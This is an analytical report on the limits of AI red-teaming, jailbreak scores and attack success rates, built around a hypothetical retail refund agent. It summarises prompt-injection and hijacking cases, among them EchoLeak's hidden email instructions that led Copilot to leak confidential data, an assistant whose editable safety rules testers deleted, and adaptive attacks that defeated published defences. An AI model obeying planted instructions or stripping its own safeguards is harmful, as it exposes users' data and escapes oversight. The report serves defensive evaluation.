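Testers lack context partly because of how companies divide the work. Staufer and colleagues note that the makers of agent-building tools, like the makers of models, can't foresee every use. Inside organisations, red teams may also be too junior to demand more context. Ren and colleagues heard of a government project with six junior testers and 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and of another red team made up of four part-time interns. Such testers probably struggle to get an hour with the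 managers who know the business, but the interviews don't establish that. In Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026*, another vendor survey, half the respondents named a lack of internal expertise as a top barrier to securing AI, which could mean expertise in AI, in security or in the business. Limited time may be another cause, though this is also an inference. A tester on a short contract who spends two days learning a client's rules from the refund staff has two fewer days for attacks.

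The usual explanation for testing only once is the launch date. Ren and colleagues document how it affects the first test. By the time red teamers arrive, a serious finding means expensive rework and perhaps a delay. One participant's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the defenders ought to win, to avoid trouble later. After the team testing the weather product found a flaw in its basic design, managers ordered the attacks to stop. These accounts show why a company might not welcome a second test, but nobody in them describes deciding against one. It is an inference that companies skip later tests because those tests have no deadline comparable to a launch and the project's budget may have closed by then.

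The suppliers in DSIT's study gave other reasons for clients' weak interest, though only a few answered that question. They said clients had different priorities, underestimated the risk of a breach or thought their existing measures were enough. Pricing doesn't limit clients to a single test. Annual subscriptions were the most common arrangement, covering 35% of the AI security services suppliers described, although some of those may be for monitoring software rather than repeated attacks.

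## Does resistance to jailbreaks show that an application is secure?

A jailbreak score may be the only security result a company has for its AI product. Even a good score is weak evidence that the application is secure, because an attacker may want something that no developer would train a model to refuse, such as a refund.

### Jailbreaks with and without serious harm

A jailbreak against the refund agent can work or fail, and serious harm can follow or not. All four combinations are possible.

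| | Serious harm follows | No serious harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak works | A man uses role play to get his former partner's new address. The model normally refuses such requests, but the agent can look up anyone's order. | A customer gets the agent to write an obscene poem about the retailer. Nobody else sees it. |
| Jailbreak fails | The model refuses every forbidden request. But an email with hidden instructions makes the agent issue a £180 refund, and the sender repeats the trick 50 times. | The model refuses, and the payment software pays refunds only after the warehouse has scanned the returned goods. |

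In the email case, the retailer loses £9,000 even though its model has resisted every jailbreak, so resistance to jailbreaks is not enough to make an application secure. Refusal training offers little protection here because the agent's job is to issue refunds, and a £180 refund to a thief looks much like one to a customer.

An application can also be secure without resisting jailbreaks. When the agent wrote the obscene poem, it did something its developer had tried to prevent, but nobody lost money or data. This depends on the product, though. If the retailer sold homework help to children instead of household goods, the obscene text could be a serious harm. The product would then need either a model that resists jailbreaks or a filter that catches the results.

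The address leaked only because a jailbreak worked and the agent had overly broad permissions. The retailer could look for a model that refuses more reliably, but restricting the agent to the logged-in customer's orders is the better fix, because it also works against jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that a jailbreak may produce forbidden text in a chatbot without tools, but in a connected agent it can become a command to read, send or run something.

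### What Microsoft's red team found

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI Red Team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, including both bare models and complete applications. In one operation described by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team found that a service using generative AI to process videos relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling audio and video. An attacker could upload a specially made video file that caused the service to contact internal systems, and could gain extra privileges that way. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment. Jailbreak tests could not have found this flaw, because the attack doesn't involve prompting the model.

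In the operation that chained several prompt injections, the testers first wrote prompts in a less common language to learn which internal functions the application had. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make it write a script that called those functions, and running the script gave them private user data. A jailbreak suite might have covered the first step, since translation into less common languages is a familiar jailbreak technique. But a judge checking for forbidden content would probably have passed a reply that only listed function names.

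Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a flaw that outside researchers found in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. An eavesdropper could use the lengths of the encrypted pieces of a reply to reconstruct its text and infer what the user was discussing. A model that refused every jailbreak would have been just as exposed, and only a more secure way of sending the data could fix the flaw.

Bullwinkel and colleagues chose these examples from one company's work to illustrate lessons. They don't report how many of the 80 operations found ordinary software flaws or how many found only jailbreaks, so the examples show that serious failures occur without jailbreaks, but not how common they are.

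Two of the paper's five formal case studies also involve jailbreaks. In one, the testers jailbroke a model and connected it to speech software to show how a scammer could automate spoken conversations with victims. In the other, a model that accepts images usually refused to help with illegal activities when asked in text, but often complied when the testers placed the instructions on an image. Testing that model only with text jailbreaks would have produced a misleadingly good score.

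### Failures in products already in use

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found that they could steal data from users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads emails and files, by sending them an email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the attack from public information. The email's instructions looked like ordinary business text, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts did not catch them. When the user later asked Copilot about internal matters, it retrieved the email and followed the instructions to put confidential details into a web address in its answer. Copilot's software normally removed outside links but did not recognise the format of this one. The address then loaded automatically, as if it were a picture, through a Microsoft service that the security rules trusted, so the user did not have to click on anything.

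Microsoft repaired the flaw, now known as EchoLeak, by May 2025 and reported no known attacks on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The paper also describes a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. That attack sent data out from the tool's own servers, so the theft might not have appeared in the user's browser or an employer's monitoring records.

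A standard jailbreak suite would almost certainly have missed EchoLeak. Copilot was answering an authorised user with files that the user had permission to see, so there was no forbidden request to refuse. A set of hostile emails might have exposed the initial weakness, but to find the whole chain, testers would also have had to examine the link filter, the automatic loading of pictures and the list of trusted services. Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack, and parts of their explanation are inferences about software that Microsoft has not published.

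McHire, a recruitment site that most McDonald's franchisees use, is a more direct test because the researchers who broke into it had already tried to attack its chatbot. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (ian.sh), Ian Carroll and Sam Curry describe applying for a job through the chatbot, Olivia, in 2025 and attempting a prompt injection. It failed, apparently because Olivia could give only preset answers. They then entered "123456" as both username and password on a staff login page and became administrators of a test restaurant. While viewing their own test application, they noticed that the site fetched each record by its number. When they changed the number, they saw another applicant's personal details.

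Olivia would probably have received an excellent score on a jailbreak suite, and the score would have been accurate, but the suite would not have tested the login page or the record lookup.

The size of the exposure is in dispute. Carroll and Curry put it at more than 64 million applicants. Paradox.ai, which makes Olivia, replied in *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that most of the records were chats with no link to a candidate, and that the researchers had viewed the details of only five candidates. The company said the incident affected only one client, but Krebs on Security (2025) questioned how isolated it was, citing security breaches involving Paradox.ai employees in Vietnam.

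Paradox.ai also admitted that its own penetration tests had missed the problem, and that nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019. Adding conventional security tests to jailbreak testing widens the search, but testers can still overlook an ordinary flaw.

In a law firm's account on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, the model did take part in the attack, but not because of one clever prompt. The firm's testers used only the normal chat window of an unnamed consumer assistant. The assistant ran commands for them as a standard feature and helped them take full control of the cloud environment it ran in. Its safety rules were in a text file that its account could edit, so the testers removed them. They also had the assistant write an email with hidden instructions for another assistant, to show that an attack could spread between users.

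The firm says such failures may come from a series of ordinary-looking requests. A jailbreak suite might have produced some worrying replies, but it probably would not have revealed that the assistant could rewrite its own rules. The account is limited as evidence because the firm does this kind of testing for clients and doesn't name the product, which prevents outsiders from checking what happened.

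### Why the model still matters

Defenders of model-level testing can accept all of these examples and still argue that the model's resistance matters. In most agents, the model decides whether to follow the instructions in a hostile email, and software checks cannot correct every bad decision. A fraudulent refund of £180 is within the agent's limit, so the model may be the only part of the system that can detect the fraud.

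Some models resist hijacking much better than others. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to measure the difference, working with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models across 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

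In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls part of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker has to make the agent mark an important deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary, without the reply giving the user any clue that something went wrong. In most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the reply concealed it. Marking an email as read is normal for an email agent, so refusing dangerous requests would not have prevented the attack.

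Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of their attempts. They hijacked every model at least once, but the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. All 13 models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation before writing their instructions. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any filters that normally protect their models. The rates are useful for comparing models, but because of these conditions they aren't forecasts for deployed products. Anthropic proposed the competition and its Claude models did best, but participants did not know which model they were attacking.

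Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models, and the most resistant models again did best. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while 0% of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that hijacks a strong model is therefore much more likely to work on a weaker one than the other way round.

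CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such comparisons can help users judge the risks of models they might adopt for agents. The retailer could make the email attack harder by renting a more resistant model, without rewriting its software. Choosing the cleverest model would not bring the same benefit, because Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to hijacking. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

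However, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks in the competition worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel. Dziemian and colleagues suspect the attacks exploit a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions. They call for defences outside the model, including limits on what an agent can do and designs that stop untrusted text from steering it.

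In *INFUSE* (2026), a more recent benchmark for indirect prompt injection, attacks compromised the agent in 19.6% of runs on average, with rates of 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku's score for completing legitimate work fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. An attacker who fails to hijack the refund agent might still stop it from serving customers.

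These results are a strong reason to test the model against hijacking, but a weaker reason to run jailbreak suites, which don't measure resistance to hijacking. A retailer that has only a jailbreak score needs to know whether models that resist jailbreaks also resist hijacking.

### Whether one kind of resistance predicts the other

A model that is much worse than others at resisting jailbreaks can also be much worse at resisting planted instructions. NIST reported that when CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, the most secure of them was 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in an agent's work. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, the same model responded to 94% of malicious prompts in the jailbreak tests, compared with 8% for the US models. A developer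 that puts little work into one kind of resistance may well neglect the other.

The pattern is less clear among other leading models. In FAR.AI's leaderboard, random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for any of the other three models. But when Dziemian and colleagues reran their hijacking attacks, the earlier Grok 4 was among the more resistant models, in the same group as OpenAI's. This contrast is only suggestive because the model versions and tests differ.

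*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) comes closest to testing the relationship directly. Wang, Han and colleagues ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 through several existing tests. InjecAgent measures whether an agent resists instructions hidden in the data it reads. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes when its user requests it. To test resistance to jailbreaks, they sent each model 50 forbidden requests in three jailbreak formats.

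The study compared the tests by rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated. Across 19 models, jailbreak resistance had a correlation of 0.72 with safety on AgentHarm after an adjustment for general knowledge, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.17 to 0.97. Some agreement is unsurprising because both tests measure whether a model goes along with a harmful request from its user. The correlation with AgentHarm was the strongest adjusted correlation in the study, so the link between jailbreak resistance and InjecAgent was weaker.

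The scores for individual models show how far AgentHarm and InjecAgent can diverge. In both columns, 1 is the safest possible score.

| Model | Safety on harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | Resistance to hidden instructions (InjecAgent) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Mistral Large | 0.24 | 0.81 |

Of the 18 models with scores on both tests, Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm but almost the worst on InjecAgent, where about two-thirds of the attacks against it succeeded. GPT-4.1 nano was the best on InjecAgent but below average on AgentHarm. Across all 18, the rank correlation between the published scores is about −0.24, too weak in such a small group to distinguish from no relationship.

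AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a small model such as Llama 3.1 8B may look safe partly because it can't do the tasks. Some models also gave many unusable answers on InjecAgent, Wang and colleagues ran each test only once per model, and newer models may behave differently. Even so, a buyer who ranked these models by how they handled harmful requests would have learned almost nothing about which ones resist hidden instructions.

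A single score for prompt injection can also hide differences between types of attack. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) compares 34 models using 210 of the strongest attacks from a set of 194,331 collected from players of an online hacking game. It separates attacks typed by a user from attacks hidden in data, and attacks that change an answer from attacks that trigger a tool. The best and worst models varied with the type of attack, so Bazinska and colleagues advise developers to choose a model with a specific use in mind. They also acknowledge that the model is only one component of an agent's security. For example, their method can show how a model reacts to a poisoned document, but not how likely the application is to retrieve that document.

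A model that resists jailbreaks may still give the harmful help that jailbreak tests are meant to detect. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking when evaluators used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it either, although an automated system that adapted its attacks succeeded sooner against it than against closed US models. But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent such help when a request isn't openly malicious, so somebody who wanted it might not need a jailbreak.

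## What an attack success rate can and cannot show

Suppose the retailer does test its refund agent with 200 hostile emails. Four of them produce a refund, so the report gives an attack success rate of 2%. That rate depends on the agent, but also on the tester's choice of attacks, scoring rule and sampling method, as Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

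Published attack lists mostly contain prompts that worked on earlier models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, and found that strong jailbreaks carried over most reliably between models that represent text in similar ways. A low success rate may therefore mean that the target differs from the models the list was written for, or that its developer has already trained it on the list.

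In an experiment published in January 2025, CAISI measured how much the success rate can depend on the choice of attack. It used AgentDojo, a public test bed where agents work with simulated email, travel, chat and banking tools. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random sample of the office tasks, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

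The model was the same, so the rise in success rate from 11% to 81% came from the new attacks. Setting tasks aside for testing also guards against an attack that works only on the tasks its designers practised on. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target's environment. This was one experiment on a model that has since been replaced, and the gap may be larger or smaller for current models.

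*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps across 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The automated attacks worked in a loop. In one version, a language model wrote several variants of an attack, the software tried them on the target, and a second model graded the results from 1 to 10. The first model then used the grades and the target's responses to write better variants, and the loop continued for up to 800 queries. The table compares this search with a fixed attack template from AgentDojo for two models and some of the defences.

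| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside data | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious data | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
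| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed template never hijacked GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A company that tested only with the template would have got a perfect score for any of these products, including the unprotected one.

PIGuard did better than most defenses, with an attack success rate of at most 71%. On another model, attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know how it worked and 95% of the time when they did.

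These figures don't predict how well an ordinary attacker would do. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and feedback, including the filters' own confidence scores, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They also left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside data, because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defences suit a limited range of tasks, but because the study left them out, it doesn't show that an adaptive attacker can break every kind of defence.

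As a group, human attackers did better than the automated search. More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the humans because it matches a crowd against a single run of the software. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. An automated attack may therefore match a good individual tester but still miss weaknesses that a crowd would find.

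### One try or many

In the same competition, no more than 2.4% of individual submissions succeeded against MELON on any of the six models tested in that part of the contest. Both this figure and the 100% are attack success rates, but the 100% is the share of scenarios in which anybody succeeded.

Simple probability connects the two kinds of rate. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that the chance of failure is 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, and the chance of at least one success is:

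1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each email to the refund agent has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 63% chance of getting at least one refund. How much this matters depends on the harm. If each refund is £180, the expected loss from 100 emails is also £180, and it grows in proportion to the number of emails. If the emails aim to extract the whole customer database, one success is enough, so the figure that matters is the 63% chance of at least one success.

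Real attempts are rarely fully independent. An attacker who learns from failures will succeed more often than the formula predicts. A retailer that blocks a sender after three suspicious emails reduces *k*. According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), earlier research found that success over many tries reflects operational risk more accurately than success on a single try.

CAISI tested the effect of repeating attacks using five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single try to 80% after 25 tries.

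That is a much smaller rise than the formula gives if every attack had the same 57% chance of success. The chance of 25 failures in a row would then be 0.43²⁵, or less than one in a billion, so the average should have been almost 100%. The chances must have been uneven, with some attacks succeeding often and others hardly ever. For example, if four tasks had a 71% chance each and the fifth had none, the average would be 57% after one try and 80% after 25. CAISI did find large differences between tasks, and running a malicious script was both likely to succeed and highly damaging. An average across tasks can't show this, and it gives a harmless email the same weight as a ransom demand.

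One attack can look better than another because it was given more tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their own jailbreak method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival. Their method got 392 tries at drawing a harmful reply to each request, while the rival got one. With 392 tries, even a method with a 1% chance of success per try would have a success rate of 98%.

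Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 supposedly forbidden requests to another Llama 2 model, 50 times each, with no jailbreak and on a setting that makes its replies more random. For 83% of the requests, a judge counted at least one of the 50 replies as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, although the two studies used different judges. Much of that jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repetition. The models are old, but counting any success among many tries raises the rate for new models too.

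### What a clean result proves

A tester might send the refund agent 300 hostile emails and find that none of them works. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the tester can therefore rule out rates above about 1%, but not rates below it. Kaur gives 299 trials as the minimum for this standard. The true rate could still be just under 1%, and at that rate an attacker who sends 100 emails is more likely than not to succeed at least once.

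If no attack succeeds in *n* trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes roughly 30,000 trials without a success.

A list of 520 prompts provides good evidence about common failures, so Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. A clean result is about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. The list provides almost no evidence about rarer failures, since a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%.

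The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they test the kind of attack that matters. If the 300 emails are rewordings of one trick, they may provide little more evidence than a single email. If they are all in English, they don't establish a limit on the success rate of attacks in Welsh.

Better attacks can reduce the number of trials needed. In Kaur's invented example, an adaptive campaign breaks an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, so a single failed campaign is nine times as likely if the system is safe. But if a campaign breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often, the tester can't use its result to distinguish them. When a very strong attack hijacks nearly every version of an agent, its success rate barely separates good defences from bad ones, and the effort required may be more informative. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search by Nasr and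 colleagues typically needed 13 queries to hijack the undefended agent and 46 to hijack the one with PIGuard, counting only the scenarios in which it succeeded.

A tester who can repeat a successful attack doesn't need this arithmetic to show that the attack is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exclude it from their criticism of success rates.

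### Thousands of copies of one attack

A long list of successful attacks may contain few different ideas. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates what this means for developers who retrain an agent on the attacks a red team finds.

The researchers ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith seemed much more effective. It hijacked the model on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies on 40 new tasks, using three attacks that neither copy had been trained on. The most successful of the three hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

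They repeated the comparison with a second model and a second retraining method, and also tried their own attack tool, PIPETTE-Red. In the table, "reward" means the model earned a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker, and "imitation" means it learned to copy recordings of correct behaviour.

| Model and retraining | Tasks hijacked of 40, RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
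|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups and did better by one task in the fourth. Of the three gaps, only the first is large, at eight tasks out of 40, and even that could be partly due to chance. The other two are only one or two tasks. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because the researchers chose ones on which simple attacks had already hijacked an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

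He and his colleagues suspect that the existing tools reuse the same tricks. Once a tool finds one that works, such as telling the agent that it has already finished the user's task, it can earn its reward by using that trick everywhere. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording rather than technique. RL-Hammer's own developers had reported that it could pass its variety check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

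To test this explanation, He and colleagues sorted the successful attacks by technique and used a language model to grade how well those techniques accounted for unseen attacks. The scores for RL-Hammer and PISmith soon stopped improving as their collections grew. However, the researchers have not checked the grader against human judgement, and they acknowledge that repetition may not be the only cause of the weaker defence.

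PIPETTE-Red earns an extra reward for successful attacks that use a new technique. It found 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either rival, and gave the strongest defence in all four set-ups. A large collection is therefore not in itself a bad sign, but its size is a poor measure of how much it covers. *AutoPI* (2026) likewise argues that evaluations should consider coverage as well as a headline success rate. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, suggests that when a vendor says it tested an agent with thousands of successful attacks, buyers should ask how many of them were really the same.

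The study also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones. SecOPD, an existing defence for a larger Qwen model, let through about 0.5% of fixed attacks on average, but an adaptive search beat it in 30% of the 40 hard tasks. The full PIPETTE system, which adds a new retraining method, let through a similar share of fixed attacks, and the same search beat it in only 5% of the hard tasks. Part of each system's gap between fixed and adaptive results comes from the harder tasks.

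"Adaptive" also covers a wide range of effort. Nasr and colleagues used a powerful model to write attacks against a large model protected by a defence called Meta-SecAlign, and hijacked it in 96% of cases. A test by He and colleagues used a much smaller attack writer against a small model with the same defence, and succeeded in 12.5% of the hard tasks. The results aren't directly comparable, because the small model was difficult to hijack even without the defence. But a buyer who hears that a test was adaptive still needs to know how strong the attacker was.

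### Who decides that an attack worked

Testers can't read thousands of replies, so they usually leave the judging to another model. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked four such judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled as harmful or not. One was a classifier trained for the job, and the others were general chat models with instructions to grade. Gao's accuracy figures imply the following success rates for the same replies:

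| Judge | Replies counted as successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% |

A vendor could therefore report either 3% or 53% for the same model replies. When Gao added a polite refusal to the start of a harmful reply and left the rest intact, the chat models changed their verdict in 39% to 88% of the cases they had previously judged correctly. Gao used small, free models and did not tune their instructions, so larger commercial judges may do better.

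In *ShallowDefend* (2026), AI judges agreed only moderately on individual replies, so the paper reports its results under several judges. According to *The Great Pretender*, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that, on average, AI judges do only slightly better than a coin flip when rating attacked models.

Using the same judge for everything does not make a comparison fair. If *a* is the true success rate, the rate a judge reports will on average be:

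(share of real successes it catches × *a*) + (share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − *a*))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and miscounts 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. This could happen if one model writes longer replies or refuses in an unusual style.

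Repeated attempts give a judge more chances to mistake a harmless reply for a successful attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that methods which generate many candidates can accumulate these false alarms. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will still appear to succeed at least once in 100 tries about 63% of the time.

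The requests may also be poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test whether models break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They thought one prompt clearly asked for something that would break the rules, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answered the two harmless prompts would still have been marked as unsafe.

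Software checks of an agent's actions, such as searching the payment records for a refund, avoid some of these problems, but people need to supervise them too. CAISI had to fix bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios, and Nasr and colleagues used human judges to settle appeals when the automatic check went wrong.

An agent can also get a low attack success rate by doing less of its job. A refund agent that ignored every email, for example, would never carry out an attack sent by email. In one test by He and colleagues, a filter called PromptGuard cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-4B from 46% to 0.24%. But the agent finished only 16% of its users' tasks while under attack, compared with 32% without the filter, because PromptGuard discards a whole email or document when it finds something suspicious in it.

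### What a fixed list is good for

A fixed list of attacks is easy to run and repeat. If an old attack works, the retailer has found a weakness without needing an adaptive one. Many attackers will also copy attacks they find online, and Nasr and colleagues accept that even the filters they broke have some value against unsophisticated attacks.

Fixed lists are also suitable for comparing models and for regression testing after a change, if every system gets the same number of tries and someone has checked the judge's errors on each system.

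The list needs maintenance. CAISI calls public test frameworks an important foundation for research, but its staff spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo. They added tasks in which the attacker tries to run a program on the user's computer, steal files in bulk or send personalised phishing emails, and the agent frequently followed the attacker's instructions. *AutoPI* extends a list in another way, using a benchmark's fixed templates as the starting point for an adaptive attack.

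The retailer could build its own list by keeping every email that has fooled the agent, along with a few variants of each. It should report the result with its conditions, such as "we tried 200 known attacks once each, and the payment records show that none worked".

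## What testers miss when they do not know the business

A tester can use payment records to confirm that the refund agent paid a customer £140, but needs to know the returns policy to judge whether the retailer owed her the money.

Business context might help testers decide where to look for failures, recognise a failure in a reply that reads well, or rank their findings by the harm each could do. A study that supports one of these benefits may not be evidence for the others.

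### Starting from the damage

A tester who works backwards from possible damage, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do, needs business context from the start.

For the refund agent, the tester would first ask the staff who handle refunds which outcomes they could not accept. Suppose one answer is refunding opened bedding, which the retailer doesn't take back for hygiene reasons. The tester then works backwards from the payment. The software paid because it accepted a refund command, and the agent wrote that command because it judged the item returnable. It may have done so because a customer described a slept-on mattress topper as unused, a help page was outdated, or an email contained hidden instructions. The tester can try all three, and only the hidden instructions require an attacker.

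Other unacceptable outcomes lead to other tests:

| Outcome | One route to it | What the tester needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds one parcel twice | A customer complains by email and again through the web form | The two channels create separate case numbers |
| The agent refuses money that the retailer owes | A customer writes that a kettle "went bang" and never uses the word "faulty" | What the retailer owes for faulty goods |
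| The agent gives away a birthday present | A husband asks what is arriving at his address this week | Several customers can share an address |

The agent might apologise to the owner of the mattress topper for her bad night's sleep, then tell her that it has refunded her £140 and that she needn't send anything back. A content filter that looks for abuse, threats or sexual material would let this through. When another customer asks when his toaster will arrive, the agent replies that it is coming on Tuesday and that he could always try bread in the meantime. A filter might flag the sarcasm, but the delivery date is right and the retailer could reasonably give the problem its lowest priority, although a funeral director using the same agent would probably treat sarcasm towards customers as more serious.

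### Recognising a failure

Microsoft's red team uses models to judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the models are less reliable at judging content about medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In several operations, the team relied on subject experts because neither its own members nor a model could assess the content. The paper gives no error rates, so its claim rests on one large team's experience.

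In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals to test models with realistic clinical requests. Their 376 prompts, each put to four versions of ChatGPT, produced 1,504 responses. The team judged 20.1% of the responses inappropriate, and six medically trained reviewers re-examined the responses.

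Anyone with a calendar could have caught some of the errors. Asked for the due date of a patient whose last period began on 1 September, one model proposed adding 280 days but gave 30 November as the answer. Other errors were harder to spot. One patient's notes mentioned "SCDs", devices that squeeze the legs to prevent blood clots, but the model's response was that the patient was receiving nothing to prevent clots. A reader who didn't know the abbreviation would have had no reason to doubt this. In another response, all three scientific references were real, but none supported the advice.

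Chang and colleagues had no comparison group of testers without medical training, so their study can't show how many errors such testers would have missed. The models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, are also old. But the examples show how a team of computer scientists could miss a dangerous answer. None of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had red-teamed with experts from outside computer science.

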